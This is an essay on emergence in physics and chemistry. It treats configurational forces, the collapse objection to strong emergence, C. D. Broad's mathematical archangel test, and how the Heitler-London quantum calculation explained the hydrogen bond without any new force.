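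The Axilrod-Teller energy would pass almost every test in the triangle experiment. It depends on how the atoms are arranged and disappears when one atom leaves, and no sum of pair energies can reproduce it. Three argon atoms in an equilateral triangle would show a residue, though it would point outwards. But Axilrod and Teller derived this energy from quantum mechanics using only the electrical forces between pairs of particles (electrons and nuclei), so it is not configurational. A residue between atoms is therefore weak evidence for a new force, since ordinary electrical forces also produce such residues.

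The philosopher of physics Jeremy Butterfield would accept calling such an effect emergent. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience* (2011), he uses the word for behaviour that is novel compared with that of the parts and robust, meaning that it stays the same under various assumptions about them. He argues that emergence in this sense is compatible with deducing the behaviour from a theory of the parts. The claim that a configurational force exists is much stronger, because it implies that no such deduction is possible.

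The history of van der Waals forces is a reason to judge that claim cautiously. For more than fifty years physicists had good evidence for the attraction but could not derive it. Anyone who called it fundamental in 1900 would have been wrong, even though the evidence at the time was consistent with that view.

### Whether the power belongs to the parts

Suppose now that the triangle experiment has gone perfectly and that the particles have no parts to explain the 0.54. A philosopher could still deny that the triangle has a power of its own. Elanor Taylor, in *Power emergentism and the collapse problem*, defends a general argument of this kind against strong emergence. Applied to the triangle, it runs:

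1. A force is configurational only if the arrangement has a power that the particles lack.
2. Whenever three of these particles form this triangle, each feels an extra pull of 0.54.
3. Each particle therefore has a disposition to take part in the extra pull when two others join it in a triangle. It has this disposition even when it is alone, just as dry salt is soluble.
4. A complete list of the particle's properties includes this disposition.
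5. From the complete lists for the three particles, together with their positions, the extra pull follows.
6. So the triangle has no power that the particles lack, and the force is not configurational.

The second premise is the result of the experiment, and the third is hard to deny once one accepts that result. The argument depends mainly on whether the disposition belongs on the list and whether configurational forces need the first premise.

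An early version came from the logician Kurt Grelling. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, in *On the Idea of Emergence*, report his point that no whole can have emergent characteristics if we count all the properties of its parts, since hydrogen, for example, has the property of forming a transparent liquid when suitably combined with oxygen. They proposed specifying in advance which properties of the parts count, leaving out any that already include the power to form the whole, which makes emergence relative to the chosen list.

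Broad (1925) had seen the issue more than twenty years earlier in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, where he gave two descriptions of silver chloride. On one, silver and chlorine each have countless "latent" properties, each showing only in the presence of a particular other element, so nobody knows all the properties of silver until it has reacted with chlorine. On the other, silver has only the properties it shows when it is not reacting, and chemists lack a law for working out the compound's properties from them. He gave the same pair of descriptions for the chemical compounds in a living body. He allowed that the two might differ in theory but thought them equivalent in practice, because on either description chemists have to examine silver chloride itself to find out what it does.

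McLaughlin suggests that the field of a configurational force could originate with the particles, each of which would have a field with a value of zero until the particle joined the right configuration. Such a field is very nearly a latent property, but he, too, evidently does not think this makes the force any less configurational.

Sydney Shoemaker holds that emergence consists in latent powers. In *Kim on Emergence*, Shoemaker (2002) distinguishes the "micro-manifest" powers that account for a particle's behaviour in ordinary circumstances from "micro-latent" powers that show only when particles are combined in special ways. He thinks emergence requires both kinds. He accepts the third premise of the collapse argument, but takes it to describe an emergent power rather than ruling one out.

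Taylor would reply that this leaves no real difference between the emergent power and its base. If the particle already has the disposition, calling the power new is a decision about which properties to count. Excluding dispositions altogether would save some cases, but she regards the restriction as ad hoc and points out that other versions of the problem do not involve dispositions. The restriction would also be awkward in mechanics, because charge itself looks like a disposition to attract and repel, which a particle displays only when another charge is nearby.

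Her own solution is to give up the metaphysical claim. On her account, a property is emergent if no explanation is available of why parts in a certain relation always produce it. The latent disposition does not explain this. Saying that the particles pull harder in a triangle because they are disposed to do so only repeats the fact. This seems right about explanation, but it does not address whether there are new forces, since an explanation can be unavailable without there being a new force.

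Fritzman (2024), in *Collapsing Strong Emergence's Collapse Problem*, objects to the argument on different grounds, claiming that the relation between the parts would involve a physically impossible amount of information. This objection may help with organisms, but it doesn't help with the triangle, because three distances specify the relation completely.

Taylor considers four replies by Umut Baysan and Jessica Wilson, who defend strong emergence as a view about causal powers. In two replies, they grant that the base has the new power in some sense but call it indirect or "lightweight". In a third, they attribute the emergent property to a new object, distinct from the one that has the base properties. In the fourth, which is the most useful here, they classify powers by the fundamental interactions that ground them. Being able to fall is grounded in gravity, and being able to bond with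 an electron is grounded in electromagnetism. The disposition in the triangle would be grounded in neither. Even if each particle has this disposition, it is new because it is a disposition to take part in an additional interaction.

Taylor objects to this reply on two grounds. First, she doubts that anyone can sort powers cleanly, since the power to dive seems different from the power to fall and yet depends on the same gravity. Second, she argues that the difference between the interactions now explains everything, so the account of emergence adds nothing. This may be a fair criticism of a general theory of emergence, but it doesn't undermine the idea of configurational forces, because the question was always whether there is an additional interaction. Dosanjh (2020), in *Emergent Causal Laws and Physical Laws*, describes the collapse problem as the worry that a sufficiently expansive physical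 ontology can account for emergent properties. Anyone who expands the ontology to include W has accepted what the emergentist wanted to say about motion.

We can also distinguish the two kinds of disposition fairly naturally by counting how many particles are needed to display them. Mass and charge need two, while the disposition in the triangle needs three. Even if we attribute all of them to the individual particle, we can still ask whether any of them needs more than two particles and follows from none of the others. If one does, there is a configurational force in the sense that matters for mechanics. The definition therefore doesn't require the collapse argument's first premise, that the power must belong to the arrangement.

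The argument does threaten the claim that wholes act on their parts. If the powers belong to the particles, one can say that the particles move one another and that the triangle does nothing further. This differs from Jaegwon Kim's better-known objection that a whole's powers would be redundant beside those of its parts. Shoemaker thinks that, on either view of emergent properties, wholes can influence what their parts do later. Baysan, in *Causal emergence and epiphenomenal emergence*, finds a conflict between two claims that emergentists often combine. The first is that the base necessitates the emergent property by law, and the second is that the property has new causal powers. Measuring the triangle would not help them decide, since everyone in the dispute expects the force on each particle to be 4.00.

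## Broad's test of what could be deduced in principle

Someone who knows only how pairs of particles behave will predict the wrong acceleration for the triangle, however well they calculate. In the second chapter of *The Mind and Its Place in Nature*, Broad made this kind of failure his criterion for emergence. He had already discussed the subject in *Mechanical explanation and its alternatives* (1919), and he thought the dispute between mechanists and vitalists was unsatisfactory because neither side had said clearly what it meant. He also suspected that both sides should have asked whether chemistry reduces to mechanics before asking the same about life, since chemical reactions already look very different from collisions between billiard balls.

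### Wholes of the form R(A, B, C)

Broad wrote R(A, B, C) for a whole that consists of parts A, B and C in a relation R. To call the properties of such a whole emergent is to make four claims:

1. There are wholes that consist of A, B and C in the relation R.
2. All wholes of this form have certain characteristic properties.
3. A, B and C can also occur in wholes where the relation is of another kind.
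4. Nobody could deduce the characteristic properties, even in theory, from the most complete knowledge of A, B and C in isolation or in wholes of other forms.

Mechanists and emergentists agree that the parts and their arrangement determine the properties of the whole. Broad had no doubt that silver and chlorine completely determine the properties of silver chloride, meaning that these properties appear when, and only when, the two elements combine in the right way. The two sides disagree about whether the law behind this regularity follows from other laws.

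Mechanism in this sense is a loose requirement. A biologist who thinks that the behaviour of organisms follows from the physics and chemistry of lifeless matter counts as a mechanist, even if they also think that oxygen and hydrogen are ultimately different kinds of stuff. Broad contrasted this with a much stricter ideal, which he called Pure Mechanism. It allows only one kind of stuff, whose particles differ only in position and motion, and only one basic kind of change, change of position. Particles influence one another in pairs according to a single law, and a single rule combines these influences to give the behaviour of any larger group.

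Newtonian gravitation comes close to this ideal, with an inverse-square law for pairs of bodies and vector addition for larger systems. The physics of 1925 did not come close, because it needed both protons and electrons, with masses as well as charges, and nobody had reduced the laws of electromagnetism to forces along the line between two particles. So the failure of Pure Mechanism would not show anything special about chemistry.

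Pure Mechanism rules out configurational forces by definition, because it allows particles to act on one another only in pairs. Ordinary mechanism allows some such forces. A force that any three particles exert on one another would make a triangle of particles emergent, but it would not make a living cell emergent, because a biologist could learn the force's law from lifeless groups of three.

### How the behaviour of parts combines

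According to Broad, explaining a whole by its parts always takes two independent pieces of information. One is how each part behaves separately. The other is a law of composition, which gives the behaviour of the whole from the behaviour of the parts and their arrangement.

His simplest example is a tank with two taps, one of which delivers 300 cubic centimetres of water a minute when running alone and the other 200. It does not follow that both together deliver 500, because if they draw on the same pipe, each may run more slowly when the other is open. Even if each delivers its usual amount, the tank will gain only about 498 cubic centimetres if the first tap runs at 80 °C and the second at 10 °C, because water changes volume when hot and cold mix. Only experience with taps running together shows whether the amounts add.

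Broad thought the same of two forces that act on a body at an angle. Experiments show that the resulting motion is the vector sum of the motions each force would produce alone, but nobody could learn this by studying the forces one at a time. He also repeated Bertrand Russell's point that a vector sum is not really a sum. A velocity of 5 miles an hour does not contain velocities of 3 and 4 miles an hour as parts, the way a bag of five apples contains three apples and two more. We can say only that the joint effect is a fairly simple mathematical function of what each force would have done alone. This removes much of the contrast that Mill drew between mechanics and chemistry.

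Vector addition works everywhere in mechanics. Physicists have checked it on bodies of very different composition and complexity, so they can apply it with some confidence to a body nobody has examined. Broad called this experience a "suppressed premise", so familiar that people overlook it and imagine they are predicting the whole from the parts alone. It allows a man who has never seen a clock to work out how one will run, provided he knows how the clock is put together, the general laws of motion, and how springs and rigid bodies behave in other machines.

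Silver chloride seemed different. Broad said that, on any view, studying silver and chlorine separately cannot reveal a law of composition. He also made the stronger claim that studying other compounds does not help. It would help if chemists had a general formula for compounds, into which they could put the values for silver, chlorine and the structure, as an astronomer puts masses and a distance into the law of gravitation. It would also help if one law gave the properties of every silver compound from those of silver, and another did the same for chlorine. So far as anyone knew, no such laws existed. Broad therefore called the law for silver chloride "unique and ultimate". Chemists could discover it only by studying samples of silver chloride, and could extend it only to other samples of it.

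This was an exaggeration, as Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) pointed out in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. In 1871 Dmitri Mendeleev used the periodic table to predict an unknown element and several of its compounds. With no sample of the element or its chloride, he expected the chloride to be a liquid boiling a little below 100 °C. Chemists found the element, germanium, in 1886, and its chloride boils at about 86 °C.

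Broad could easily have accommodated the example. He acknowledged many laws about families of compounds. A particular group of carbon, oxygen and hydrogen atoms makes a compound acidic, and replacing chlorine with bromine or iodine may change a compound's properties in a regular way. Mendeleev likewise extrapolated from the known compounds of neighbouring elements. His method refutes the claim that every compound has a law of its own, but it does not connect any compound with the behaviour of electrons and nuclei. That gap mattered more to Broad's argument than whether silver chloride had its own law.

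### The archangel

Broad needed to explain the phrase "even in theory" because a chemist might fail to predict a compound for uninteresting reasons. The mathematics may be too hard, and nobody can look at an atom to see how it is built. Broad therefore proposed to "replace Sir Ernest Rutherford", the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, "by a mathematical archangel" who can calculate without limit and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks.

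Suppose first that mechanism is true of chemistry, so that all atoms consist of positive and negative particles that obey the same elementary laws everywhere, and one law of composition holds however complicated the whole. The archangel could then deduce from the atoms of an element which other elements it combines with, in what proportions, which of the compounds survive heating, and how they react with one another. It would not need to see any of these substances in bulk.

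If chemistry is emergent, the archangel cannot predict how silver chloride will behave until it has observed some, even though it sees every electron in silver and chlorine and calculates without error. Even after observing some of the compound's properties, it could not deduce the rest. On the mechanistic view, human chemists could also make this second deduction in principle, by inferring the structure of the atoms from a few observed properties and working out the others from that structure.

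Unlike Laplace's intelligence, which knows every force, Broad's archangel knows only the forces that appear in other wholes. It would get the triangle wrong the first time and right afterwards, so Broad's test doesn't depend on whether the world is deterministic. The test also distinguishes precisely between what can't be deduced in principle and what is merely too hard for chemists to calculate, since such a calculation would be no obstacle to the archangel. Mill and Morgan had no means of drawing this distinction.

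Broad argued that even if chemistry were mechanistic, the archangel could not predict the smell of ammonia. He imagined a textbook entry according to which nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through them, and the product has three atoms of hydrogen to one of nitrogen, dissolves readily in water and has a pungent smell. The archangel could deduce everything but the last item. It could work out what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and to the olfactory nerves, but not that these changes come with a smell at all, let alone this one, "unless someone told him so or he had smelled it for himself". Broad called laws that connect the movements of particles with smells, colours and other such qualities "trans-physical".

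Broad was much less confident that chemical behaviour was emergent than that smell was. He said that salt and silver chloride were emergent "so far as we know", thought it very probable that all atoms consist of charged particles, and saw nothing impossible in a mechanistic chemistry or biology. He argued that nobody could ever prove a law about movement to be emergent, because the failure to deduce it might always be due to ignorance of the microscopic structure or to bad mathematics. He thought that such explanations were logically ruled out for smell, and that no knowledge of structure would ever be enough to deduce it.

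His reason was that motion differs from qualities such as colour. A direction and a speed are enough to describe a motion that nobody has witnessed. But a person who had never seen sky-blue could not form the idea of it by thinking about colour in general or about all the other shades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the ammonia passage as an early version of the knowledge argument against physicalism. The archangel knows every physical truth and still has something to learn, so some truths are not physical. The encyclopedia adds that this alone would not make Broad an emergentist, because someone who believed in immaterial souls could accept it too.

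Only the tentative claim concerns forces. If the archangel correctly predicted every movement of every particle in the nose and the nerves, no configurational force would be at work there, even though the smell would remain unexplained. A successful theory of the chemical bond could therefore refute what Broad said about silver chloride without affecting what he said about ammonia. Even if the smell of ammonia could not be deduced, that would not be evidence that compounds exert configurational forces on their atoms.

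### Orders and the laws between them

Broad thought that if emergence is real, material things form a hierarchy of "orders". Things of order B consist of things of the next lower order, A, but have properties that nothing of order A has. Nobody could deduce these properties from the structure of the B-things and the A-properties by any law of composition found at lower levels. A trans-ordinal law connects adjacent orders. It is an irreducible statement that things of the lower order, in certain proportions and arrangements, form a whole with certain properties. An intra-ordinal law connects properties within one order.

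The properties of a high-order thing then fall into three classes. Its "ultimate characteristics" are peculiar to its order, and only a trans-ordinal law links them to the parts. Broad's example was reproduction, if living things form an order. "Reducible characteristics" are also peculiar to the order, but the archangel could deduce them. Broad thought many facts about the heartbeat might be reducible, since they could follow from the body's special structure and the ordinary mechanics and chemistry of lifeless things. "Ordinally neutral" properties, such as mass, are the same at every level. On this classification, most of what an organism does could be reducible even if a few of its powers are not.

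Broad saw nothing mysterious in trans-ordinal laws. Once scientists have found one, they can use it to make predictions and design experiments like any other law. Its only peculiarity is that they cannot discover it until they have an actual specimen.

Such a law connects a structure with the properties that the whole has at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Emergent Properties* contrasts this relation with Mill's heteropathic laws, which link causes to their later effects. The difference matters less in chemistry than it may seem, because most chemical properties are dispositions to react, and when substances react their atoms move. If silver chloride has a disposition that does not follow from the lower-level laws, its particles will sometimes move differently from what those laws imply. The philosopher of chemistry Robin Hendry reads Broad this way, as holding that the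 parts of an emergent whole sometimes behave differently from how they would if reductionism were true. On this reading, an emergent chemical property would come with a configurational force, though Broad did not put it in those terms.

Broad was less careful about which other wholes the archangel may study. In the schema they are all wholes "not of the form R(A, B, C)", in his definition of mechanism they are wholes "of a simpler kind", and in his account of orders they belong to lower levels. Suppose the extra pull acts among any three particles, and the archangel has examined squares of four particles but never a triangle. It could probably work out the law for three from squares of various sizes and then deduce the triangle's behaviour. The triangle would then not be emergent according to the schema, but it would be if only simpler wholes count. It also matters what counts as the same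 form. If a triangle with slightly longer sides has a different form, the archangel can learn the law from that triangle, and hardly anything is emergent. Broad must have meant that such triangles share a form and that the archangel may study only simpler wholes, since otherwise his levels disappear.

### Learning the laws of mechanics from experience

One objection to the test is that it makes everything emergent. Hempel and Oppenheim report Grelling's observation that nobody can derive the weight of a water molecule from the weights of its atoms without a law to connect them. The law that weights add is an empirical generalisation, and not quite exact. Nagel (1961), in *The Structure of Science*, made a similar complaint about the clock. Its behaviour does not follow from the properties and organisation of its cogs and springs alone, because one also needs a theory of mechanics. Mechanics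 covers only the clock's motion, and does not predict changes in its temperature or the magnetic forces that its moving parts may produce. These would therefore be emergent relative to mechanics, although emergentists would hardly mean to count them as emergent.

But Broad had already said, in discussing the taps and the suppressed premise, that nobody can predict a whole from its parts without a law learned from experience. His test is whether a law learned from other wholes applies to the one in question. A chemist who has weighed many compounds, but never water, can deduce what water weighs, but according to Broad, no chemist could deduce how silver chloride reacts from studying other compounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives this reply on his behalf, and it seems decisive. The clock's temperature raises no special difficulty either, since physicists learned the laws of heat and magnetism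 from things other than clocks.

Other critics focused on novelty. Charles Baylis argued in 1929 that novelty accompanies every change (Goldstein 2006, *Emergence is not ordinary change*). Moving a book from one shelf to another creates a new pattern on both shelves. Ten years later, W. T. Stace added that whether we call an effect new depends on what interests us, and that novelty is compatible with strict determinism. *Novelty, indeterminism, and emergence* gives his example of an element from a distant star combining for the first time with one from our sun, under laws that held all along.

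These arguments are awkward for Morgan, who described evolution as a series of genuinely new things, but not for Broad, whose definition does not depend on novelty. His archangel could easily deduce the bookshelves. Nagel also distinguished whether something is new from whether it can be deduced. The first time ammonia dissolved in water was a new event on earth, yet someone with a good theory of atoms might have deduced it beforehand. Conversely, the weight of bodies cannot be deduced from geometry, but there is no reason to think that bodies had shapes before they had weight.

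### Emergence relative to a theory

Hempel and Oppenheim had a more far-reaching criticism. Besides the list of permitted attributes, they thought, one has to specify what counts as a part and which theory is available before it makes sense to ask whether a property is emergent. The volume of a brick wall follows by addition from the volumes of its bricks but not from the volumes of its molecules. Similarly, a solution of lactic acid from muscle rotates the plane of polarised light. A chemist can predict this from the presence of a carbon atom with four different groups attached, but only with a theory that includes a law connecting such atoms with rotation. They therefore proposed this definition:

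A characteristic W of an object is emergent relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and a class of attributes G if nobody can use T to deduce the occurrence of W from the G-attributes of the object's Pt-parts.

Replying to a critic that same year, Hempel and Oppenheim compared calling an event "unpredictable" without qualification to calling a single straight line "parallel". A phenomenon that is emergent today may not be emergent tomorrow, and they concluded that emergence reflects the scope of our knowledge rather than a trait of things.

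Nagel agreed and pointed to the history of atomic theory. In the early nineteenth century, John Dalton gave atoms few properties beyond those needed to explain the proportions by weight in which elements combine. Valency and the heat of reactions could not be deduced from his theory, but a growing number of such facts could be deduced from later ones. Nagel thought it misleading to ask what follows from the "nature" of atoms, because we can state that nature only through a theory. Still, he did not reduce emergence to ignorance, because whether a statement follows from a given set of others is a matter of logic, and learning more about atoms does not change what follows from the old set.

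All this is right about the claim that nobody can at present deduce something, but Broad claimed more. *Supervenient and Yet Not Deducible* describes both him and Morgan as treating emergence as an objective feature of the world, and the archangel shows how he could do so. In Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, we can take the parts to be the ultimate particles, the attributes to be those that particles show in simpler wholes, and the theory to be all the true laws that hold there, whether or not anyone has discovered them. Silver chloride is then either emergent or not, regardless of the date.

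The drawback of Broad's test is that nobody has the archangel's theory. Chemists have to use the best theory they know, so in practice every verdict about emergence is provisional, as Broad accepted. His view differs from Hempel and Oppenheim's relative one mainly over what to say when a deduction finally succeeds. They would say that the property was emergent relative to the old theory but is not emergent relative to the new one, whereas Broad would say that it was never emergent.

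The result of Broad's test depends on what the archangel is assumed to know. *Macromolecular networks and intelligence in microorganisms* (2014) applies a similar test to the biochemistry of single cells, but excludes knowledge of the state of the whole system. By that test, all the features of microbial intelligence that the paper describes are expected to be strongly emergent. A clock might also count as strongly emergent if the archangel did not know how tightly its spring was wound.

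Hempel and Oppenheim also feared that belief in absolute emergence encourages "an attitude of resignation" and so stifles research. Broad recognized this danger and recommended trying as hard as possible to explain complex things by simpler laws, since people usually learn something even when they fail. But he pointed out that chemistry had become a large and reliable science long before anyone thought of electrons, and that taking mechanism for granted can lead people to ignore awkward facts, as he thought it had in attempts to treat the mind mechanistically.

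Nagel replied that the ammonia example is a truism, because no statement containing the word "smell" follows logically from premises that do not contain it. Even an archangel could not make the deduction. *Malicious Philosophies* (1943), an essay in *Partisan Review*, had made the same point about deducing the transparency of water from the properties of hydrogen and oxygen.

Nagel's rule of logic is correct, but it treats two different cases, transparency and smell, alike. In the physicist's sense, water is transparent if light passes through it. The archangel can deduce transparency, defined this way, from how light and molecules interact, so the missing word is no great obstacle. If "smell" meant only a reaction in the nerves followed by a wrinkled nose, the archangel could deduce that too, but Broad's point was that such a definition would leave out the smell itself. Many physicalists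 now reply that an archangel smelling ammonia for the first time would acquire a new way of thinking about a physical fact it already knew. These physicalists disagree with Broad, whereas Nagel's rule leaves the question open.

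## How quantum mechanics explains a chemical bond

Walter Heitler and Fritz London were young physicists who had come to Zurich on Rockefeller grants to work with Erwin Schrödinger, according to *Introducing Groups into Quantum Theory (1926–1930)*. In 1927 they calculated the bond between two hydrogen atoms from Coulomb's law and Schrödinger's wave equation, which was then a year old, without using anything chemists had learned from hydrogen molecules.

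### Wavefunctions, energy levels and exclusion

In quantum mechanics, an electron has a wavefunction, ψ, instead of a definite orbit. The wavefunction describes the electron's state by assigning a number to every point in space, and the square of that number gives the probability of finding the electron near that point. *Quantum mechanics, strong emergence and ontological non-reducibility* (Gambini, Lewowicz and Pullin, 2013) illustrates this with electrons that pass one at a time through a barrier with two slits. Each electron makes a single dot on a screen, but after many electrons the dots form the striped pattern of a wave that went through both slits.

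The stripes appear because wavefunctions can be added. If a and b are two possible wavefunctions, a + b is another, called a superposition. The probability is then

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The cross term 2ab makes a particle more likely to be found in some places, and less likely in others, than if the separate probabilities were added. The chemical bond depends on a cross term of the same kind.

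An electron near a nucleus can have only certain energies, its energy levels, much as a guitar string can sound only certain notes. The lowest level is the ground state. It exists because squeezing a wavefunction into a smaller space makes it steeper, and a steeper wavefunction has more kinetic energy. Schmidt, Ivanic and Ruedenberg (2014), in *The Physical Origin of Covalent Bonding*, work this out for a hydrogen atom whose electron cloud has an adjustable size α:

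E = 1/(2α²) − 1/α

The first term is the kinetic energy and the second is the electrical attraction. Lengths are in bohrs (1 bohr is 0.529 ångströms, or 0.529 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres), and energies are in hartrees (1 hartree is 27.2 electronvolts). The energy is −0.375 at α = 2, −0.5 at α = 1 and zero at α = ½. The atom settles at α = 1, where the energy is lowest. The electron does not fall into the nucleus because a smaller cloud would gain more kinetic energy than it lost in potential energy.

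Electrons also have a property called spin, which can point up or down. A wavefunction for several electrons must change sign whenever two of them trade places. If two electrons were in the same state, trading them would change nothing, so the wavefunction would have to equal minus itself. Only a wavefunction that is zero everywhere does that. Two electrons can therefore have the same spatial state only if their spins are opposite. This rule, called the exclusion principle, limits which wavefunctions are possible but adds no term to the energy.

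### The energy of four particles

A hydrogen molecule consists of two nuclei, A and B, each a single proton, and two electrons, 1 and 2. Its Hamiltonian has a kinetic part and a potential part:

T = p_A²/2M + p_B²/2M + p₁²/2m + p₂²/2m

V = 1/R + 1/r₁₂ − 1/r₁A − 1/r₁B − 1/r₂A − 1/r₂B

Here p is momentum (p²/2m is the same quantity as ½mv²), M is the mass of a proton, m is the mass of an electron, and R is the distance between the nuclei. The other distances are labeled by the two particles they separate. Of the six terms in the potential part, one is for the repulsion between the nuclei, one is for the repulsion between the electrons, and four are for the attraction between each electron and each nucleus.

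Each term concerns one particle or one pair, and none refers to the molecule as a whole. The same expression describes two hydrogen atoms a metre apart. The Hamiltonian has no seventh potential term like the W of the three-particle triangle. *Nonadiabatic QED Correction to the Dissociation Energy of the Hydrogen Molecule* (Puchalski, Komasa and colleagues, 2018) reports the most accurate calculation anyone has made for a molecule, and that calculation starts from this Hamiltonian with nothing added.

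Most calculations use the Born-Oppenheimer approximation, which relies on the fact that a proton is about 1,836 times as heavy as an electron and so usually moves far more slowly. The physicist finds the lowest energy of the electrons with the nuclei a fixed distance apart, repeats this for many distances, and plots energy against distance. If the curve has a dip, the atoms bond. The position of the dip gives the bond's length, and the depth of the dip gives the bond's strength. Some philosophers argue that holding the nuclei still conflicts with quantum mechanics. Huggett, Ladyman and Thébault (2026) deny this in *On the Quantum Theory of Molecules*.

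In 1927 the Danish physicist Øyvind Burrau treated the nuclei as fixed to study two protons sharing one electron, a case the old quantum theory had failed to explain. As *The genesis of the quantum theory of the chemical bond* (2013) recounts, he solved the equation numerically and found that the energy dips by 2.76 electronvolts when the nuclei are about 2 bohrs apart, in encouraging agreement with experiment. The electron spends much of its time between the nuclei. Because of the cross term, adding the wavefunctions of an electron around A and an electron around B puts about 26 per cent more charge at the midpoint than there would be if the electron were around A half the time and B the other half.

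### Heitler and London's calculation

Nobody can write down an exact solution to the equation for two electrons, so Heitler and London built an approximate one from the solutions for free atoms. *Screening in the Heitler-London Model* (da Silva, Vieira and colleagues, 2025) goes through the calculation term by term.

When two hydrogen atoms are far apart, electron 1 is around nucleus A and electron 2 is around nucleus B. If φ_A and φ_B are the atoms' ground-state wavefunctions, the pair's wavefunction is the product φ_A(1)φ_B(2), and its energy is exactly the sum of the two atoms' energies.

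Suppose first that this product stays the same as the atoms approach each other. Each atom is then a proton inside a rigid cloud of negative charge, and the atoms attract each other a little as their clouds overlap. The formulas of da Silva and colleagues give an attraction of at most 0.53 electronvolts, when the nuclei are about one ångström apart. The real bond is nine times as strong. An ordinary electrical calculation with undisturbed atoms therefore greatly underestimates the bond's strength, as chemists before 1927 would have expected.

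But the electrons are identical, and the product φ_B(1)φ_A(2), with the electrons the other way round, has the same energy. Heitler and London therefore used superpositions of the two:

ψ₊ = φ_A(1)φ_B(2) + φ_B(1)φ_A(2)

ψ₋ = φ_A(1)φ_B(2) − φ_B(1)φ_A(2)

Their energies, compared with two separate atoms, are

E₊ = (J + K)/(1 + S²)

E₋ = (J − K)/(1 − S²)

J is the small attraction between the rigid clouds. K is the cross term, the energy that comes from having both products at once. S measures how much the two atomic wavefunctions overlap. It falls from 1 when the nuclei coincide to 0 when they are far apart, and K also goes to 0 as they separate.

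At a separation of 0.87 ångströms, J is −0.45 electronvolts, K is −4.19 electronvolts and S² is 0.47. The plus combination therefore has an energy of −4.64/1.47, or −3.16 electronvolts, and the minus combination has an energy of about +7.1 electronvolts. E₊ is lowest at this separation and rises steeply as the nuclei come closer. E₋ has no minimum, so atoms in that state repel each other at every distance.

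The electrons' spins determine which curve applies, because the whole wavefunction must change sign when the electrons trade places. The plus combination stays the same under this exchange, so the spin part has to change sign, which requires opposite spins. The minus combination already changes sign, so it goes with parallel spins. One spin state goes with the plus combination and three go with the minus, so two hydrogen atoms that meet with random spins are on the repulsive curve three times out of four.

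The quantum explanation of the bond also accounted for valency. Lennard-Jones (1929) credited London with connecting electron spin to the chemists' rules of valency and to Lewis's electron pair. A hydrogen atom has one electron without a partner of opposite spin, so it can form one bond. Once two hydrogen atoms have paired their electrons, no unpaired electron is left for a third to bond with. A helium atom's two electrons are already paired, so helium forms no molecule of this kind. Before 1927, chemists knew the valencies of hydrogen and helium from experiment.

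The result was quantitatively poor. Heitler and London could only estimate one of the integrals in K, and their curve gave a binding energy of about 2.2 electronvolts, according to *Ionization and Dissociation Energies of Molecular Hydrogen* (Doran, Roth and colleagues, 2026). The physicist Yoshikatsu Sugiura then evaluated the integral, as Weinbaum (1933) noted, and this raised the figure to 3.16 electronvolts. The measured bond has a depth of 4.75 electronvolts and a length of 0.74 ångströms, so the completed calculation gave two-thirds of the binding energy and made the bond 17 per cent too long.

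Bohr's 1913 figure of 251 kilojoules per mole, or 2.6 electronvolts, was closer to the true value than Heitler and London's first figure, so accuracy was no reason to prefer the new theory. Its advantage was that the error had a known source. Heitler and London had assumed that each electron keeps the wavefunction it has in a free atom, which can hardly be right when another nucleus is an ångström away. The variation principle guarantees that no trial wavefunction can give an energy below that of the true ground state, so any wavefunction that gives a lower energy is a better one. Physicists could therefore improve the calculation without knowing the answer in advance, which Bohr's orbits did not allow.

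### Why exchange is not a further force

Physicists called K the exchange energy, and some soon wrote that "exchange forces" hold molecules together. Schmidt and colleagues describe this as a rather formalistic answer to why atoms bond. Exchange forces sound like what the emergentists were looking for, since two atoms would exert them only when they are close and their spins are opposite.

K has three parts, each an average of terms already in V. At 0.87 ångströms, the repulsion between the nuclei contributes 7.8 electronvolts, the repulsion between the electrons 7.1, and the attraction of each electron to the other atom's nucleus −19.1, for a total of −4.2. (The kinetic energy and the attraction of each electron to its own nucleus are already in the energy of the separate atoms.) Changing the strength of Coulomb's law in this formula would change K, and without the six electrical terms there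 would be no exchange energy.

The word "exchange" should also not be taken literally, to mean that the electrons hop back and forth and that the hopping pulls the atoms together. In a state of definite energy, the probabilities do not change with time, so there is no hopping to observe. Burrau's molecule has only one electron, and so no exchange between electrons, yet its bond is more than half as strong as that of ordinary hydrogen.

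Exchange energy depends on a rule, with no counterpart in classical physics, for how the wavefunctions of two electrons combine. The forces involved are all electrical, but the electrical terms produce exchange energy only because the wavefunctions combine this way.

### Closing the gap

Improving the wavefunction closed most of the gap within six years. The table gives the depth of the dip that each calculation predicted.

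| Calculation | What it allowed for | Depth (electronvolts) |
|---|---|---|
| Heitler and London 1927, with Sugiura's integral | Wavefunctions of free atoms | 3.16 |
| Wang 1928 | Electron clouds that can shrink | 3.76 |
| Weinbaum 1933 | Both electrons on the same atom some of the time | 4.02 |
| James and Coolidge 1933 | Electrons that avoid each other | 4.72 |
| Kołos and Roothaan 1960 | The same, with many more terms | 4.747 |

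S. C. Wang found that the energy is lowest when each cloud is as compact as it would be around a nuclear charge of 1.166 instead of 1. Sidney Weinbaum added states in which one atom has both electrons and the other has none. According to the Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Valence-Bond Theory of the Hydrogen Molecule*, these states make up about 6 per cent of his best wavefunction. Hubert James and Albert Coolidge made the largest remaining gain by including the distance between the electrons in their wavefunction, which had 13 adjustable terms. Electrons repel each other, but Heitler and London's function has no term for the distance between them. It tends to put them around different nuclei, but does little to keep them apart when both are between the nuclei.

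None of these people changed the Hamiltonian. All of the improvement from 3.16 to 4.747 came from solving the same equation more accurately.

Pulling a real hydrogen molecule apart takes 4.48 electronvolts, not the full 4.75, because the nuclei vibrate a little even in the ground state. Spectroscopists measure this dissociation energy in inverse centimetres, of which about 8,066 make an electronvolt. James and Coolidge's work implied a value of 36,104 inverse centimetres, with an uncertainty of 105. Hans Beutler soon measured 36,116, with an uncertainty of 6, and remarked on how good the purely theoretical value was.

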